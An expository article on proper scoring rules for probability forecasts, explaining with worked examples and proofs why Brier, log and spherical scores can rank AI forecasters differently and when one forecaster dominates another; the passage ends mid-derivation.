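# When Proper Scoring Rules Disagree About Which AI Forecaster Is Better

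## Proper scoring rules and how two of them can disagree

A probability forecast for a yes/no event is a number p between 0 and 1. A scoring rule is a formula S(p, y) that turns the forecast and the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no) into a score. To grade a forecaster, an evaluator averages the scores over many questions. If scores are written as losses, a lower average is better.

Two standard scores can rank two AI forecasters differently on the same yes/no events. One forecaster may have the better average Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, while the other has the better average log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

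Two proper scoring rules can rank different language models first. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models on five different scores and found that the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score while the log-trained model had the best log score. Among tournament sites for human forecasters, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Some AI benchmarks use both scores. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), for example, grades language models by accuracy, Brier score and log score on 345 past questions, such as whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users.

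### Honest reporting as the best policy

The Brier score was created to address a problem in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters who are being graded often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their grade than to predict the weather, so they may announce something other than what they expect. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a grading formula that gave them no reason to do this.

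The modern definition makes the aim exact. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected loss is then q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a lower expected loss than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea to 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. (They write scores as rewards, so in their paper higher is better.)

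A line of algebra for each shows that squared error passes the test and absolute error fails it:

- Expected squared error: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
- Expected absolute error: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The first expression is smallest only when p = q, because its second term does not depend on p. The second expression is linear in p, so its minimum lies at one end. A forecaster who thinks the event more likely than not minimizes expected loss by reporting 1, and one who thinks it less likely than not does so by reporting 0. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%, so exaggerating lowers the expected loss. Under squared error, the expected losses are 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

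Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that properness matters regardless of anyone's incentives, so it matters even for a machine with no incentive to misreport. An evaluator using an improper score can rank a distorted forecast above the correct one, even when outcomes follow the probabilities in the correct one. Used in training, such a score would push a model toward the distorted forecast.

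### The Brier, log and spherical scores

Three strictly proper scores appear often in the literature on yes/no events. They are easiest to compare in terms of r, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. r is p if the event occurred and 1 − p if it did not.

| Score | Loss | Range | Loss at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − r)², the same as (p − y)² | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Log | −ln r | 0 to infinity | 0.693 |
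| Spherical | 1 − r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | 0 to 1 | 0.293 |

Brier's original version added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the values in the table. Both versions are still in use, and a score of 0.19 on Brier's original scale is 0.095 on the scale used in the table.

The log score goes back to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society that suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good even proposed that the funding of Britain's Met Office should vary with its score.

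The spherical score comes from psychology, and Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to Roby in 1964. The forecast can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and the belief as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). Dividing by the square root rescales the forecast arrow to length one, so its tip lies on a circle, or on a sphere when there are more outcomes, which gives the score its name. For a given belief, the expected loss then depends only on the angle between the two arrows, and it is smallest when they point the same way, at p = q.

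Only the log score is unbounded. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then happens has an infinite loss on that question, and so an infinite average however good the other forecasts are. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) report a case in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, among forecasts of solar flares one day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.184, better than the 0.193 of a method from Trinity College Dublin. But the Korean forecasts' mean log score was infinite, while the Dublin method's was 0.587.

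Opinions differ on whether that is a fault. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected in 1998 that the log score treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin" and called this value judgement unacceptable. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends that evaluators always include the log score, largely because it depends only on the probability placed on the actual outcome, not on how the forecaster spread the rest. That argument applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, because for a yes/no event the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so every score has this property.

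Evaluators often cap the loss. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses a probability floor of 0.001 in its log loss, which limits the loss on any single question to about 6.9. With that floor, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance has a slightly lower expected loss from reporting zero than from reporting 0.2%, so the capped score is no longer proper for probabilities near 0 or 1.

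### Ten questions and two forecasters

The three scores can disagree even in a small example. Of ten questions, five resolve yes and five resolve no. Forecaster A is bold and usually right, giving a probability of 0.95 to the true outcome on nine questions but only 0.01 to an event that happens on the tenth. Forecaster B is cautious and gives 0.68 to the true outcome every time. The last column shows the results if B gives 0.65 instead.

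| Average loss | A | B at 0.68 | B at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1003 | 0.1024 | 0.1225 |
| Log | 0.507 | 0.386 | 0.431 |
| Spherical | 0.1002 | 0.0952 | 0.1195 |

With B at 0.68, A leads on the Brier score, and B leads on the log and spherical scores. With B at 0.65 and the same outcomes, A also leads on the spherical score, and B leads only on the log score.

A does slightly better than B on nine questions and much worse on one, so their ranking depends on how a score weighs the nine small gains against the one large loss. On the Brier score, A's penalty is 0.0999 lower than B's (at 0.68) on each of the nine good questions, or 0.899 lower in total, and 0.878 higher on the bad one, so A finishes just ahead. On the log score, A's penalty is 3.01 lower across the nine questions but 4.22 higher on the bad one, so B finishes ahead. The spherical score falls between them, with A gaining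 0.844 and losing 0.895, which puts B narrowly ahead. The scores weigh moderate caution against a rare confident mistake differently because each gives different weight to the probability thresholds at which people act on a forecast.

A's advantage on the Brier score is about 0.002, which a single further question could easily reverse, while B's advantage on the log score is 0.12. The example is arguably a near tie on the Brier score and a clear win for B on the log score. The Brier scores would stay close even if A's mistake were worse. If A had given the missed event a probability of zero, its Brier score would be 0.10225, still slightly better than B's, and its log score would be infinite.

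### Imperfect forecasters and unlimited data

The disagreement may persist even with many more than ten questions. Waghmare and Ziegel state that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will come out ahead in the long run under any proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. This is because properness constrains what a forecaster should report given its beliefs, but not how two forecasters who are both wrong should be ranked.

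Under every strictly proper score, the expected loss is lowest when the report equals the true probability. Scores can disagree because the loss rises at different rates on either side of that point. For the Brier score it rises by (p − q)², where q now stands for the true probability, so errors of the same size add the same loss in either direction. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) shows that when two forecasts miss the truth by equal amounts in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% gets the better expected log score, while the more confident one gets the better expected spherical score.

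If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% and one who always says 90% get the same expected Brier score. Their expected log losses are 0.526 and 0.545, which favours 70%, and their expected spherical losses are 0.186 and 0.183, which favours 90%. If the second forecaster says 89% instead, slightly nearer the truth, the Brier score ranks 89% ahead of 70%, but the log score still ranks 70% first, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. Machete proves that such pairs exist for any true probability other than 0, 1/2 and 1.

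The spherical score does not always favour the bolder forecaster. Machete's result concerns equal errors around a single true probability, and in the ten-question example, with B at 0.68, the spherical score ranks the cautious forecaster first. Proper scoring rules can also disagree about forecasts of continuous quantities. Du considers a quantity that follows a bell curve and two forecasters who get the centre right but the spread wrong, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The log score ranks the wide forecast first. The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off value, ranks the narrow one first, and the spherical score gives them equal scores.

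Machete is guided by a 1971 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage that any grounds for choosing among scoring rules must lie in how real forecasters depart from the ideal. Proper scoring rules can still agree about forecasters who depart from it. When one forecaster scores better than another under every proper rule, the first is said to dominate the second.

### Calibration and discrimination

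The two main ways a forecaster can fall short of the ideal are poor calibration and poor discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen 30% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. Someone who says 50% on each of the ten questions above is perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten events happen, but has no discrimination. Similarly, Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%.

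The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. B's AUC is a perfect 1, because B gave 0.68 to all five events that happened and 0.32 to all five that did not. A's is 0.8, because the event to which A gave 0.01 happened, and that forecast is lower than the 0.05 A gave to each of the five events that did not happen. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If B changed every 0.68 to 0.95 and every 0.32 to 0.05, the AUC would stay at 1 and the Brier score would fall from 0.1024 to 0.0025. B's weakness is therefore poor calibration, specifically underconfidence.

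Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two qualities within a single score. Their method first recalibrates the forecasts, replacing each one with the observed frequency among similar forecasts while never reversing the forecaster's order. The improvement from this step measures miscalibration. The recalibrated forecasts' advantage over a constant forecast at the overall frequency measures discrimination. The average score then equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves, which is the same for every forecaster. Ten questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in earnest, but the method can still be applied to the example:

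| | A: miscalibration | A: discrimination | B: miscalibration | B: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
| Log | 0.236 | 0.423 | 0.386 | 0.693 |

Under both scores, A is better calibrated and B discriminates better. On the Brier score, A's calibration advantage is 0.0855 and B's discrimination advantage is 0.0833, so A wins narrowly. On the log score, A's advantage is 0.149 and B's is 0.270, so B wins comfortably.

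## Theory: every proper score is a weighted average over decision thresholds

Every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted average of the losses of hypothetical users, each of whom acts when the forecast exceeds a different probability. Proper scores differ only in the weights they give these users, which is why the ranking of forecasters A and B changes from one score to another. Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination shows how A and B differ, but not why their ranking changes.

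### When to act on a forecast

Suppose a farmer can pay C to protect a crop from frost, and would lose a larger amount L if frost hit the unprotected crop. If the probability of frost is p, the expected loss without protection is pL, so protection is cheaper on average when pL > C, or p > C/L. The ratio C/L is the farmer's decision threshold, θ. If protection costs 100 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the farmer should protect the crop whenever the forecast probability of frost is above 10%.

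Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Other decisions have the same structure, such as a city's decision to cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60% (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*).

Some of the farmer's costs are not the forecast's fault. When frost comes, even a farmer who knew the future would pay C. Subtracting what a perfectly informed farmer would have paid leaves only the cost of mistakes:

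- A false alarm (protecting when there is no frost) costs C.
- A miss (failing to protect when there is frost) costs L − C.

Dividing by L puts farmers with large and small fields on the same scale. A false alarm then costs θ and a miss costs 1 − θ, which gives the elementary score S_θ(p, y):

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| p > θ, so the user acts | 0 | θ |
| p ≤ θ, so the user does not act | 1 − θ | 0 |

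Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe such losses as regret relative to an all-knowing oracle.

The model also applies when protection is only partial. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With the umbrella she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Without it she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She loses at least 1 in the rain either way, so a miss adds a loss of 4 − 1 = 3, while a false alarm adds 2. Her threshold is the false-alarm loss divided by the sum of the two, 2/5, and her rescaled losses are 2/5 for a false alarm and 3/5 for a miss. In general, a user with threshold θ regards a false alarm as θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as a miss, which is 1.5 times for the city with the fireworks.

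The model assumes that users minimize their expected loss, and that neither the forecast nor the user's action changes the chance of the event. Both assumptions are safe for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but the second would fail if a published forecast of a bank run helped to start one.

Each elementary score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, their expected loss is (1 − q)θ when the report is above the threshold θ and q(1 − θ) when it is not. The second expression minus the first is q − θ, so the expected loss is lowest when the report is on the same side of θ as q, and an honest report always is. But the elementary score is not strictly proper, because every report on that side does equally well. With a threshold of 0.4 and a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.41 and 0.99 have the same expected loss.

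Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, is closely related to the elementary score at θ = 0.5. That score gives every mistake a penalty of one half, so its average is half the error rate. An evaluator who ranks forecasters by accuracy therefore ranks them only for users whose decision threshold is 50%.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that a proper score for yes/no events, apart from technical exceptions, has the form

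S(p, y) = ∫ S_θ(p, y) w(θ) dθ,

where the integral runs over thresholds from 0 to 1 and the weight w(θ) is never negative. Conversely, every such weight function produces a proper score. If the event happens, the users who make a mistake are those with thresholds at or above p, who did not act. If it does not happen, they are those with thresholds below p, who did. The formula therefore splits into two:

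- S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ, from θ = p to θ = 1
- S(p, 0) = ∫ θ w(θ) dθ, from θ = 0 to θ = p

For example, suppose w(θ) = 2 at every threshold and the forecast is 0.7. The first integral is then (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the second is 0.7² = 0.49. These are the two possible Brier scores for that forecast.

Any weight function gives a proper score. Suppose a forecaster believes q but reports p. Only users with thresholds between p and q act differently than they would if the forecaster reported q, and each of them makes the worse choice, which raises their expected loss by |θ − q|. Reporting p instead of q therefore raises the forecaster's expected loss by the weighted total of |θ − q| over the thresholds between p and q. That total cannot be negative, so the score is proper. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, the total is positive whenever p differs from q, and the score is strictly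 proper.

The converse takes a little calculus. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), a philosophy paper on measuring the accuracy of beliefs, gives a short proof for smooth scores. In terms of losses, it runs roughly as follows, with S′ standing for the rate at which the loss changes as p rises:

1. For a forecaster with belief q, the expected loss q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0) is lowest at p = q. Its slope there is zero, so q·S′(q, 1) + (1 − q)·S′(q, 0) = 0.
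2. Rearranging gives −S′(q, 1)/(1 − q) = S′(q, 0)/q. Call this common value w(q).
3. At any report p, the slope of the expected loss is then (p − q)·w(p). If w were negative over some range, a forecaster whose belief lay in that range could do better by moving away from it, and the score would not be proper. So w is never negative.
4. Step 2 also gives S′(p, 0) = p·w(p) and S′(p, 1) = −(1 − p)·w(p). Integrating the first from 0 to p and the second from p to 1 produces the two formulas above.

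Step 4 assumes that a perfect forecast has zero loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that this loses little generality, because adding a constant to the loss for either outcome does not affect whether a score is proper. It also does not change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions, since the same amount is added to each forecaster's loss.

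Step 2 also provides a quick test for improper scores. For absolute error, the left side is 1/(1 − q) and the right side is 1/q. These are equal only at q = 1/2, so no weight function exists. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) applies the test to the error raised to any positive power r. The two sides are then r(1 − q)^(r−2) and r·q^(r−2), which agree at every q only when r = 2, so squared error is the only power of the error that is proper.

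### Where the theorem came from

Buja and colleagues credit the integral form to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971. Savage's version starts from H(q), the lowest expected loss available to a forecaster with belief q. A plot of H never curves upward, and the weight at each threshold θ is how strongly it curves downward there, w(θ) = −H″(θ). For the Brier score, H(q) = q(1 − q), so the weight is 2 at every threshold.

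The most general version of this result, and its interpretation as a mixture of decisions, come from Schervish (1989), *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Schervish developed a method for comparing forecasters after a finite number of forecasts, with all proper scoring rules and all simple two-option decisions as special cases. The theorem also applies to scores that jump, because it allows positive weight at a single threshold. This is necessary for the elementary scores, each of which has all its weight at one threshold. Gneiting and Raftery give the exact conditions, which concern how the score behaves at its jumps and at p = 0.

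Lumps of weight also describe users with more than two options. Suppose the owner of a building can do nothing about a possible flood and risk damage of 10, pay 1 for sandbags that limit the damage to 4, or pay 4 for a barrier that prevents it. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected costs are 10p, 1 + 4p and 4, so the owner should switch from nothing to sandbags at p = 1/6 and from sandbags to the barrier at p = 3/4. The owner's regret equals the combined regret of two simpler users, one with a threshold of 1/6 and a weight of 6 and the other with a threshold of 3/4 and a weight of 4. For example, if the owner buys sandbags and the flood comes, the total cost is 5, which is 1 more than the barrier would have cost. The first simpler user acted and has no regret, while the second failed to act and has a regret of 4 × (1 − 3/4) = 1.

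### The weights behind the three standard scores

By Step 2 of the proof, a score's weight at threshold p is the derivative of its loss when the event does not happen, divided by p.

- Brier: the loss is p² and its derivative is 2p, so the weight is 2.
- Log: the loss is −ln(1 − p) and its derivative is 1/(1 − p), so the weight is 1/(p(1 − p)).
- Spherical: the loss is 1 − (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) and its derivative simplifies to p/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2), so the weight is (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2).

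All three are symmetric, so a threshold of 99% has the same weight as a threshold of 1%.

| Score | w(θ) | At θ = 0.01 | At θ = 0.1 | At θ = 0.5 | Weight at 0.01 relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Log | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 25 |
| Spherical | (θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(−3/2) | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 0.36 |

The log score gives a user who acts at 1% about 25 times the weight of a user who acts at 50%. The Brier score weights them equally, and the spherical score gives the 1% user about a third as much weight as the 50% user.

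Only the shape of a weight function matters for ranking forecasters, because doubling all the weights doubles every score. The Brier and spherical weights have the same total, 2, so they can be compared directly. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds between 25% and 75%, and the spherical score puts 63% there. The log score's weights have an infinite total, so it is only loosely a "weighted average".

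That infinite total is why the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero when the event happens. If the forecast is zero, no user acts, not even those who would act on a one-in-a-million chance. When the event happens, they all incur a loss, which is almost 1 for those with the lowest thresholds. Because the log score's weights on thresholds near zero add up to infinity, the weighted losses do too.

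Papers differ in how they handle the Brier score's factor of two. Ehm and colleagues include it in the weight. Buja and colleagues drop it and list the Brier weight as 1. Loveday and colleagues move it into the elementary score, where the penalty is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a miss, so the Brier weight is 1 and the log weight is 1/(2θ(1 − θ)). Rankings are the same under every convention, but mixing conventions makes comparisons between weights misleading. At a threshold of 50%, the log weight is twice the Brier weight, but combining a Brier weight of 1 with a log weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)) would make it appear four times as large.

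### How the weights turn errors into losses

The weights also explain Machete's finding that equal errors in opposite directions can get different scores. Suppose again that an event has a true probability of 80%, and that one forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. The 70% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 70% and 80%, who should act but do not, and the 90% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 80% and 90%, who should not act but do. The Brier score weighs the two groups equally, so both forecasters' expected losses exceed the minimum by the same amount. The log score gives more weight to the group nearer 100%, so the 90% forecast has the larger excess, while the spherical score gives more weight to the group nearer 50%, so the 70% forecast has the larger excess.

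Buja and colleagues show that for small errors, the excess expected loss is about ½·w(q)·(p − q)², or half the weight at the true probability q times the squared error. A forecaster therefore most needs to be precise where the weight is largest. Saying 49% when the truth is 50% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and so does saying 1% when the truth is 2%. Under the log score, the first error adds 0.0002 and the second adds 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

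Levinstein interprets the weights from the position of someone who does not yet know what decisions a forecast will inform. The weight at θ is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the average stakes of such decisions. A threshold can have a high weight because such decisions are common or because their stakes are high.

One of Levinstein's examples matches the Brier score exactly. A ticket pays $2 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and its price is drawn at random between $0 and $2. A buyer who trusts a forecast of 70% will pay up to $1.40. If the event happens, the buyer has missed a profit whenever the price was between $1.40 and $2. Averaged over all possible prices, the missed profit is $0.09, which matches the Brier score of 0.09.

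The log score can closely approximate the decisions someone faces over part of the range, but it can't match them exactly, because the total stakes would have to be infinite. Levinstein considers the chance that a house will burn down within a year. Whether that chance is 1% or 0.01% matters a great deal for how much insurance to buy, much as the log score implies, but whether it is one in a million or one in ten million has almost no practical effect. Yet if the house burns down, the log score is 2.3 higher for a forecast of one in ten million than for one in a million, the same gap as between forecasts of 1% and 10%. For rain, Levinstein suggests the spherical score, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

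### The beta family

The three standard scores are only a few of the possibilities. Buja and colleagues introduced a family of scores with two adjustable numbers, α and β, and the weight function

w(θ) = θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The name comes from the beta distribution in statistics, which has the same shape when α and β are positive. Setting the two numbers equal gives symmetric scores, and raising them together moves weight from the extremes to the middle:

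| α = β | Score, up to a constant factor | Weight at 0.01 relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | Boosting loss | 127 |
| 0 | Log | 25 |
| 1/2 | Between log and Brier | 5 |
| 1 | Brier | 1 |
| 2 | Between Brier and error rate | 0.04 |
| Towards infinity | Error rate at a 50% cut-off | Towards 0 |

Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. Buja and colleagues showed that the loss it minimizes, once translated into probabilities, is a proper score that puts even more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than the log score. They think boosting probably works well despite this loss rather than because of it. The spherical score is not in the family, although its weights also peak in the middle.

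Unequal values of α and β suit users who care more about one kind of mistake. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 3, the average is 25%, and the loss is (1 − p)⁴/4 if the event happens and p²/2 − 2p³/3 + p⁴/4 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens has a loss of 0.25, while a forecast of 100% for an event that does not happen has a loss of 0.083, a third as much. Raising α and β in proportion keeps the average at 25% but narrows the spread. For example, the standard deviation of the thresholds falls from 0.19 to 0.07 when α = 10 and β = 30.

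Buja and colleagues designed the family for training models as well as grading them. When a model is too simple to get every probability right, the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. They recommend concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters for the task, which they call tailoring. The log score, the usual choice for training, gives extreme probabilities heavy weight. They warn that trying to do well at both ends of the scale can lead to poor classification at both.

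### Forecasters A and B, threshold by threshold

In the ten-question example, B always gave 68% to the true outcome, while A gave it 95% nine times and 1% once, for an event that happened. Four users with different thresholds would fare as follows:

| Threshold | Mistakes using A | Total loss | Mistakes using B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 miss | 0.90 | 5 false alarms | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1 miss | 0.75 | 5 false alarms | 1.25 |
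| 50% | 1 miss | 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 80% | 1 miss | 0.20 | 5 misses | 1.00 |

The user at 10% acts on all of B's forecasts, since even the lowest, 32%, is above the threshold, and the user at 80% acts on none. B's cautious forecasts lead to the right action every time only for the users in between. A's one bad forecast causes a miss for all four users, but it hurts the user at 10% most, because a miss does more harm the lower a user's threshold is.

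B has the lower loss for thresholds from 1% to 1/6 and from 32% to 68%. A has the lower loss from 1/6 to 32% and from 68% to 95%. At a threshold of 1/6, one miss is as bad as five false alarms. The two forecasters tie below 1%, where a user of either always acts, and above 95%, where a user of either never acts.

Multiplying the differences by each score's weights shows how much each range of thresholds contributes to the overall ranking. The next table splits A's average loss minus B's across the four ranges. Positive numbers favour B, and entries are rounded.

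| Thresholds | Lower loss | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1/6 | B | +0.0159 | +0.216 | +0.0096 |
| 1/6 to 32% | A | −0.0141 | −0.036 | −0.0149 |
| 32% to 68% | B | +0.0360 | +0.075 | +0.0479 |
| 68% to 95% | A | −0.0400 | −0.134 | −0.0375 |
| Total | | −0.0021 | +0.121 | +0.0051 |

B wins on the log score only because of the low thresholds, which contribute 0.216, more than A's two advantages combined. Thresholds between 1% and 5% account for 0.161 of that. An evaluator who expects no one to act on a probability below 5% therefore has little reason to accept the log score's ranking of these two forecasters.

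B wins on the spherical score because of the middle range. The spherical score has less weight at low thresholds than the Brier score, which reduces B's advantage there from 0.016 to 0.010. But it has more weight in the middle, which raises B's advantage there from 0.036 to 0.048, enough to put B ahead. With B at 65%, the range in which B makes no mistakes shrinks to between 35% and 65%, so the spherical score favours A.

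With equal weights throughout, the advantages almost cancel, and A finishes just ahead on the Brier score.

### Questions with three or more possible outcomes

The theorem does not extend neatly to questions with more than two possible answers, such as which of three candidates will win an election. Gneiting and Raftery prove that Savage's form holds for any finite number of outcomes, so each proper score still corresponds to a curve or surface of lowest expected losses. But we can no longer build every such surface from a simple set of elementary pieces.

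With two outcomes, a forecast is a point on a line, and a user with two options has a single threshold on that line. With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and the threshold becomes a straight border across it. The owner with the sandbags was equivalent to two simpler users, but some decisions with three outcomes cannot be broken down into two-option users. For example, someone who has to back one of three candidates should choose the most likely one. The borders between the three choices meet where each candidate has a one-third chance, and they stop there. No combination of two-option users reproduces this pattern, because their borders run all the way across the triangle.

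Ehm and colleagues conclude that using a somewhat larger set of elementary scores does not appear to be feasible for three or more outcomes, because of results by Johansen in 1974 and Bronshtein in 1978. An elementary score here is a proper score that is not an average of two different proper scores. For yes/no events, there is one elementary score per threshold. For three or more outcomes, Johansen and Bronshtein showed that every proper score has elementary scores arbitrarily close to it, so a list of them would be about as complicated as the full set of proper scores.

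Some scores still have a simple breakdown. Brier's original score is a sum of yes/no scores, one for each outcome, so the threshold weights apply to each part. The continuous ranked probability score is also built from Brier scores, one for each cut-off value, so it weights all decision thresholds equally at each cut-off.

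## Theory: when one forecaster is better under every proper score

Some pairs of forecasters have the same ranking under every proper scoring rule. One forecaster dominates another if its average loss is no higher than the other's under every proper scoring rule. An evaluator who finds dominance does not need to choose a score, because the dominant forecaster is at least as good for every user.

There are infinitely many proper scores, so nobody can compare two forecasters under each one. Comparing them under the elementary scores is enough, because every proper score is a weighted average of elementary scores.

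### No worse at any threshold

One forecaster dominates another exactly when their expected elementary score is no higher at every decision threshold. To see why, take two forecasters J and K, and let M_J(θ) and M_K(θ) be their expected elementary scores at threshold θ. Under a proper score with weight function w, J's expected loss minus K's is

∫ [M_J(θ) − M_K(θ)] w(θ) dθ.

Because the weights are never negative, the integral cannot be positive if M_J(θ) is no higher than M_K(θ) at every threshold. J then does at least as well as K whatever the weights are. Conversely, if J does worse at some threshold, it loses under at least one proper score, because the elementary score at that threshold is itself proper. An evaluator could also make J lose under a strictly proper score by putting most of the weight near that threshold.

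If J is better at some thresholds and K at others, then J does better under some proper scores and K under others. Forecasters A and B in the ten-question example are such a pair. Dominance is therefore a partial ordering, which leaves many pairs unranked.

If an event has a true probability of 80%, a forecast of 75% dominates one of 60%. Both forecasts mislead users with thresholds between 75% and 80%, but only the 60% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 60% and 75%. Ehm and colleagues extend this reasoning to many questions, concluding that J dominates K if J's forecast always lies between K's forecast and the true probability.

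J also dominates K if J's forecasts lead to no more misses and no more false alarms at any threshold. Vardeman and Meeden introduced essentially this condition in 1983, according to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. The condition is stricter than necessary, because J can make up for extra misses with fewer false alarms.

### Refinement among calibrated forecasters

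DeGroot and Fienberg proposed refinement as a further standard for comparing perfectly calibrated forecasters, who can still differ in discrimination.

Suppose forecasters D and E are both calibrated. E is at least as refined as D if someone could use only E's forecasts and random noise to produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as D's. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares this to passing E's forecasts through a noisy channel. The resulting forecasts need not match D's on any given day.

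Suppose that half of all events happen, that D always forecasts 80% or 20%, and that E always forecasts 90% or 10%. We can imitate D by replacing E's 90% with 80% seven times out of eight and with 20% otherwise, and E's 10% with 20% just as often and with 80% otherwise. Events with an imitation forecast of 80% then happen 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80% of the time, as they do when D forecasts 80%.

In general, let ν_E(x) be the share of E's forecasts equal to x, and let h(y|x) be the probability of replacing x with y. The noise must satisfy two conditions for every value y that D uses:

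- Σ h(y|x) ν_E(x) = ν_D(y), so the imitation uses each value as often as D does.
- Σ h(y|x) x ν_E(x) = y ν_D(y), so the imitation is calibrated.

A more refined forecaster dominates a less refined one. A user with E's forecasts could add the noise and act on the result, which would give the same expected loss as relying on D. At every threshold, acting on E's forecasts directly is at least as good, because E is calibrated and so the user takes the better action for each forecast. In the example, E has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and an expected log score of 0.325, compared with 0.16 and 0.500 for D.

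The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s developed a theory for comparing experiments. One experiment is sufficient for another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results, whatever the truth is. In forecasting, the forecast is the experimental result and the truth is whether the event happens. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that refinement and sufficiency are the same relation for calibrated forecasters.

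For uncalibrated forecasters, sufficiency does not guarantee dominance. In the ten-question example, B gave 68% to every event that happened and 32% to every event that didn't, so B's forecasts are sufficient for A's. Yet A has the lower loss at some thresholds. A user who knew B's record could treat 68% as certainty, but an evaluator scores the 68% as B gave it.

Another test of refinement requires no search for suitable noise. If μ is the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), and F(t) is the share of a calibrated forecaster's forecasts at or below t, the forecaster's expected elementary score is

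M(θ) = θ(1 − μ) − ∫ F(t) dt, where the integral runs from t = 0 to t = θ.

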